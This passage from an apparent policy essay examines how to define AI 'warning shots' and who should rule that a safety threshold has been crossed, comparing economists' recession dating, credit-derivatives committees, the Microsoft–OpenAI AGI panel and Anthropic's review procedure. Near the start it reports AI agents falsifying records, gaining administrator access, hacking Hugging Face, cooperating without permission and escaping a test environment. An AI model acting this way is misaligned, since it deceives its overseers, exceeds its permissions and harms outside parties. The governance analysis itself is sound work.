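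| Hid or falsified records | Yes, in about 7% of the transcripts studied | No, though an indicator light misled the operators |
| Lasted more than 24 hours | Yes | No, stable cooling returned after about 16 hours |
| Unauthorised cooperation | Yes | Does not apply |
| Similar incident within 12 months | Probably, at Anthropic or Meta | No, the closest was 18 months earlier |
| Severe enough alone | No evidence of it | Yes, the clean-up cost about $1 billion |
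| Verdict | Warning shot | Warning shot |

The Hugging Face incident has at least five signs, so it would still qualify if a critic rejected two of them. This is weak support for the definition, because anyone who writes a definition after the incident will tend to choose signs that fit it.

The definition also dates a warning shot to before the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 June, agents had used a security flaw to gain administrator access to OpenAI's internal server. They had also reached the internet, cooperated without permission and continued for weeks, which count as three signs. Axios reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. In hindsight, the company missed a warning shot two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who thinks a break-in on the developer's own server is too minor to count would choose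 a date in July.

### The near miss before Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is a fairer test because it did not shape the list of signs. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped and about half the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no detectable effects on public health, so a definition based on deaths would exclude the accident. The illustrative definition includes it only because of its cost. Without that, its two signs would have made it a borderline case.

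The more useful warning had come in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the operators' response could expose the core if a valve stuck open at higher power, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

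The illustrative definition would exclude Davis-Besse even as a borderline case, because the leak did no serious harm. It would also exclude an incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that incident a day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face. The register should therefore also include near misses that could plausibly have met the definition under slightly different conditions. These cases would not trigger a response, but other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness.

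### Where people would still disagree

People can agree that the Hugging Face incident meets a definition of a warning shot and still disagree about what it shows. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* emphasizes human choices, since OpenAI trained the models to find security flaws, gave them a hacking test and removed safeguards. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. One reader of her essay doubted that most routes to a takeover would be available that soon, and another asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the test machines from the internet.

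Both readings can be partly right. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but the agents still did something nobody had told them to do. One can call the attack a warning shot without relying on Cotra's forecast, but a drastic response is much harder to justify without that forecast.

Incidents during testing will also remain contentious. Developers remove safeguards in tests to find out what a model can do, so a rule that counted every alarming result as a warning shot would discourage useful testing. A sensible compromise is to exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment and count anything that escapes it. People would still argue about whether to count behaviour that escapes the test environment but stays on the developer's internal servers.

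In cases of misuse, whether AI gave "essential help" depends on what the attacker could have done without it. After a pandemic, investigators might never find out. A register could list such an event as unresolved, but a government would still have to decide whether to act without proof of AI's role.

Any definition based on incidents can miss a gradual loss of control, which the Institute for Security and Technology considers more likely than a sudden one. A rule could treat five borderline cases in a year as a warning shot, but the number of cases will probably rise as more people use AI, even if each system becomes safer. Dividing the count by AI use would correct for that but could hide a growing total risk. The choice between the count and the rate depends on whether the rule is meant to track the safety of a typical system or the risk to society.

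## Who should declare that a threshold has been crossed?

Even when a threshold or warning shot is carefully defined, somebody has to decide whether a doubtful case qualifies. For AI, the developer usually decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that the American government's review of new models is voluntary and gives no clearance, while Europe has no check before release. Economists and financial firms leave comparable questions to committees, and one AI contract briefly relied on a panel of experts. The table compares these bodies with Anthropic's procedure.

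| | NBER committee | Credit derivatives committees | OpenAI–Microsoft panel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Economists chosen by the NBER's president | 15 firms: ten dealers and five investors | Independent experts, unnamed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Data | Public statistics | Information from market participants | Not disclosed | The company's own records |
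| Rule for deciding | Judgment, with no published voting rule | 12 votes of 15, otherwise external review | Not disclosed | Approval by the two executives |
| Conflicts of interest | Few | Firms may gain or lose from a ruling | Both companies had money at stake | The company bears the cost of a crossing |
| What follows | Nothing automatic | Payments between buyers and sellers | The end of a revenue share and of some of Microsoft's rights | Stronger safeguards and, in some cases, outside review |

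### Economists with little at stake

The president of the NBER appoints experts in macroeconomics and business cycles to its dating committee, after consulting the chairs of the committee and the NBER's board. Robert Hall chaired the committee from 1978 until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. The Commerce Department began printing the NBER's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no list of its own. The economic historian Michael Bordo told Bloomberg News that independence from government was one reason the dates became so respected.

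These checks are formally weak, since one person makes the appointments and one chair served for 46 years. The arrangement works because the members use statistics that anyone can download, and because no payments depend on the month they name. During a long expansion, they can go years without meeting.

### Firms that rule on their own contracts

A great deal of money depends on the decisions of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees. A credit default swap is a contract that insures against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a "credit event" such as a bankruptcy occurs. If a swap covers $10 million of bonds and an auction then values them at 40 percent of their face value, the seller owes $6 million.

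Many swaps can depend on the same borrower, so the market needs one ruling that covers them all. *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025), from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), argues that clearing houses could not handle the swaps without a single ruling. Five regional committees make these binding rulings, according to a release carried by Mondo Visione. ISDA (2016) lists 15 voting firms and three consultative firms on each committee, with clearing houses as observers.

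The voting firms trade in the market they rule on. A lawyer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?* suggested explicit guidelines for firms whose clients or own investments were affected. ISDA had none at the time. Its spokesman cited other protections, namely the publication of votes and the requirement for 12 votes out of 15.

That requirement gives neither group control. The ten dealers are two votes short even if they all agree, and any four firms can prevent a decision. But ISDA (2012) explains that a question without 12 votes goes to external review, so blocking a decision does not amount to a "no". For example, the committee could not agree whether a government intervention at Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, counted as a credit event, and GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reported that independent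 senior figures from the market would review the question.

The firms have also voted on their own rules. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* records named firms' votes on an amendment to the external review process. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate governance committee. Under the charter in ISDA's *DC Governance Committee Charter Public Consultation*, the governance committee may amend the rules but may not discuss individual rulings or make recommendations about them. AI developers could copy this separation, because a body that can change a threshold while deciding whether it has been crossed can avoid an unwelcome ruling.

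Interested parties can sit on these committees because buyers and sellers want opposite answers, so their interests partly cancel out. An AI committee would lack that balance, because the people a dangerous model might harm have no firm to represent them, and developers would have a reason to vote for burdens on their competitors.

### The panel for artificial general intelligence

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI attached large financial consequences to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum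 profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The number was precise, but it came from the investors' contracts and had little to do with what AI could do. People could also have argued about whether a system was "able" to generate profits it had not yet made.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030.

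OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a "yes" and Microsoft to lose. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it could expect its stake to return only about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue share it lost. An independent panel is a sensible way to settle such a dispute, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on it or what criteria it would use.

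A panel that could choose its own definition of AGI would have great freedom over whether to declare that AI had reached it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one required evidence about AI replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are tentative.

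Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the arrangement before OpenAI declared AGI. In February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later Microsoft (2026) said that the revenue share would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the panel, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

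At Astra's launch in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Without that trigger, the panel has no declaration to verify.

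Even if it had survived, the panel would have been a poor model for safety thresholds, because it could check only a claim that AGI had arrived. That suited a contract in which the company making the claim would profit from it. With a safety threshold, a developer usually benefits from claiming that the threshold has not been crossed, so that claim most needs an outside check.

### How Anthropic decides

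Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which includes its view on whether it has crossed its thresholds. Company experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

The executives then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in the company's governance. Both bodies must approve the report only if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

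Outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the automated R&D threshold.
2. The public version leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board or the trust can find that a report meets the second condition. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the verdict that most needs checking. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed, the first condition no longer requires it to let an outsider look for the mistake.

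The November 2026 declaration exposed another gap. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the declaration concerned the company's expected progress. But the duty to seek review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold. Read literally, the policy allows Anthropic to meet its threshold without having a model that triggers the review. The policy's table of planned measures mentions outside review at this threshold, but according to a footnote the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

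Since April 2026 the trust has been able to close both gaps. It can request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, even if Anthropic has not found that a threshold has been crossed. The review may be public or private. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. This is the strongest safeguard in the procedure, though it depends on trustees who get much of their information from company briefings.

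Reviewers receive nearly the whole report, with redactions only where the law forbids disclosure or where sharing would weaken Anthropic's legal rights. They must keep trade secrets confidential but may otherwise publish what they like, including their views on whether the public redactions are justified. This gives them more freedom than METR had in its autumn investigation, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

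Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not whether the verdicts were right. When ISDA (2024) commissioned a review of the credit derivatives committees, it similarly asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision.

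The timing weakens the outside review. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. They can criticise the decision but cannot stop it. METR's voluntary review of the February report shows how much criticism can achieve. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and updated its review to cover the planned changes, but the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

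The scaling officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, two jobs that ISDA now wants to separate. The board must approve the changes after consulting the trust, but nothing prevents a change while an assessment is under way.

### When a verdict is expensive

Declaring that an AI threshold has been crossed can be very expensive for the company that holds the evidence. Anthropic's earlier policies, for example, could require it to pause development. By contrast, no company has to change what it does if the NBER's committee dates a recession to March instead of June.

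A developer can influence a finding without falsifying anything, because small choices about a test can have large effects. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests how AI agents explore unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the organiser's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both set-ups are defensible, so a developer could choose the adapter to advertise its model or the standard software to stay below a threshold.

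A company can also gain from delay. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost $10 million a month and that a dispute over the evidence lasts three months. If the safeguards start only after the verdict, the company saves $30 million. It can prolong the dispute by asking for a larger trial or finding faults in the test. Some of those faults will be real, so outsiders cannot easily distinguish stalling from good science.

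Developers sometimes have an incentive to say that a threshold has been crossed. Brockman's announcement of an AGI era was good publicity and did not hurt OpenAI under its contract. The law on share offerings gave Anthropic a reason to disclose a crossing early. A body that decides such questions should therefore be as ready to reject an exaggerated claim as a convenient denial.

### Company, rule or committee

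There is a good case for letting companies judge their own models, because they know the models best and can act overnight, as OpenAI did with Astra. They can also be candid. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to welcome them because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But a candid company still has a conflict of interest. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

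A fixed rule prevents the company from deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, and it works faster than a committee. But somebody has to choose the tests in advance, and the company then knows exactly which score to avoid. Anthropic stopped relying on preset evaluations in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. It added that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

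An outside committee can notice when a company has trained or tested its model to get a particular result. But it needs members who understand the evidence and do not depend on the companies, and there are few such people. A United Nations panel on AI faced this problem in September 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Funding a committee through a levy on all developers would at least keep it from depending on a single company.

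Access to data is harder to arrange. A committee on AI would need internal test results, records of computation and probably the model itself. Without a legal right to them, it could investigate only companies that invited it.

A committee is also slow. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic took 12 weeks from start to publication, and Anthropic's timetable for outside reviewers allows about a month. An outside committee therefore seems best for the final verdict but too slow for the first response.

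### A rule first, then a committee

A two-stage design would use a rule for the first response and a committee for the final decision. When a published test result crosses a low cut-off, the developer immediately takes provisional precautions, such as restricting access and tightening security. A committee then examines the full evidence. It either confirms and dates the crossing, which triggers the permanent safeguards, or finds that no crossing occurred and lifts the precautions.

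Parts of this design already exist. Anthropic replaced its threshold for self-copying AI with a checkpoint that called for more tests and faster preparation of safeguards when a model reached it. In its current policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences. OpenAI also handled Astra in two stages, but it made both decisions itself.

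An invented example shows what the committee would add. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 assessed models have crossed a threshold. The rule flags 90 percent of those models and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. The committee is right in 90 percent of the cases it sees.

| | Models that have crossed | Models that have not |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 |
| Rule signals | 90 | 180 |
| Committee confirms | 81 | 18 |
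| Committee lifts the precautions | 9 | 162 |
| Rule gives no signal | 10 | 720 |

With the rule alone, only 90 of the 270 signals, or a third, are correct. After the committee's review, 81 of the 99 confirmed crossings are real, or 82 percent. But misses rise from 10 to 19, because the committee wrongly clears nine models. If the committee relied on the same tests as the rule, its errors would be less independent of the rule's than the example assumes.

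The committee never sees the ten crossings that the rule missed. Checking a random tenth of the models without a signal would add 73 cases and reach only about one of the ten. It would be better to let employees, outside researchers and the developer's own trustees ask the committee to open a case. Credit derivatives committees accept requests from market participants, although the lawyer quoted by GlobalCapital worried that hedge funds might flood them with requests. The AI committee could require some evidence before opening a case.

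The main advantage of the design is that it discourages developers from delaying the committee's work. Once precautions are in force, a developer that expects the committee to clear its model loses money every month it waits, so it has a reason to hand over its evidence quickly. Refusing access would only keep the precautions in place. So the committee would have some leverage even without legal powers, as long as the developer kept to the arrangement.

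A company that expects to lose still has a reason to stall if the permanent safeguards cost more than the provisional ones. Each month of delay saves it

*monthly cost of permanent safeguards* − *monthly cost of provisional precautions*.

If these costs are $50 million and $10 million a month, stalling for three months saves $120 million. A deadline is a better solution than making the precautions almost as strict as the permanent safeguards, which would remove the incentive to stall but make the rule's many false alarms very expensive. If the company has not provided the evidence within, say, 60 days, the committee should treat the crossing as confirmed until the company does. If the company has cooperated and the members are still divided, a separate group of reviewers should decide, as in credit derivatives.

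The precautions should also cover any successor at least as capable as the model under review. Otherwise a developer could avoid them by replacing the model before the committee finished its review.

The design would move some of the gaming to the first stage, because a company that wants to avoid the committee will try to stay below the rule's cut-off. Outside testers should therefore run the test that triggers the precautions, using the set-up in which the model performs best.

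No arrangement of this kind binds a developer that can abandon it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and Microsoft and OpenAI ended their AGI clause within six months of announcing the panel. A law could bind every developer to the arrangement. Until there is one, a developer could at least promise not to withdraw while the committee is considering one of its models.
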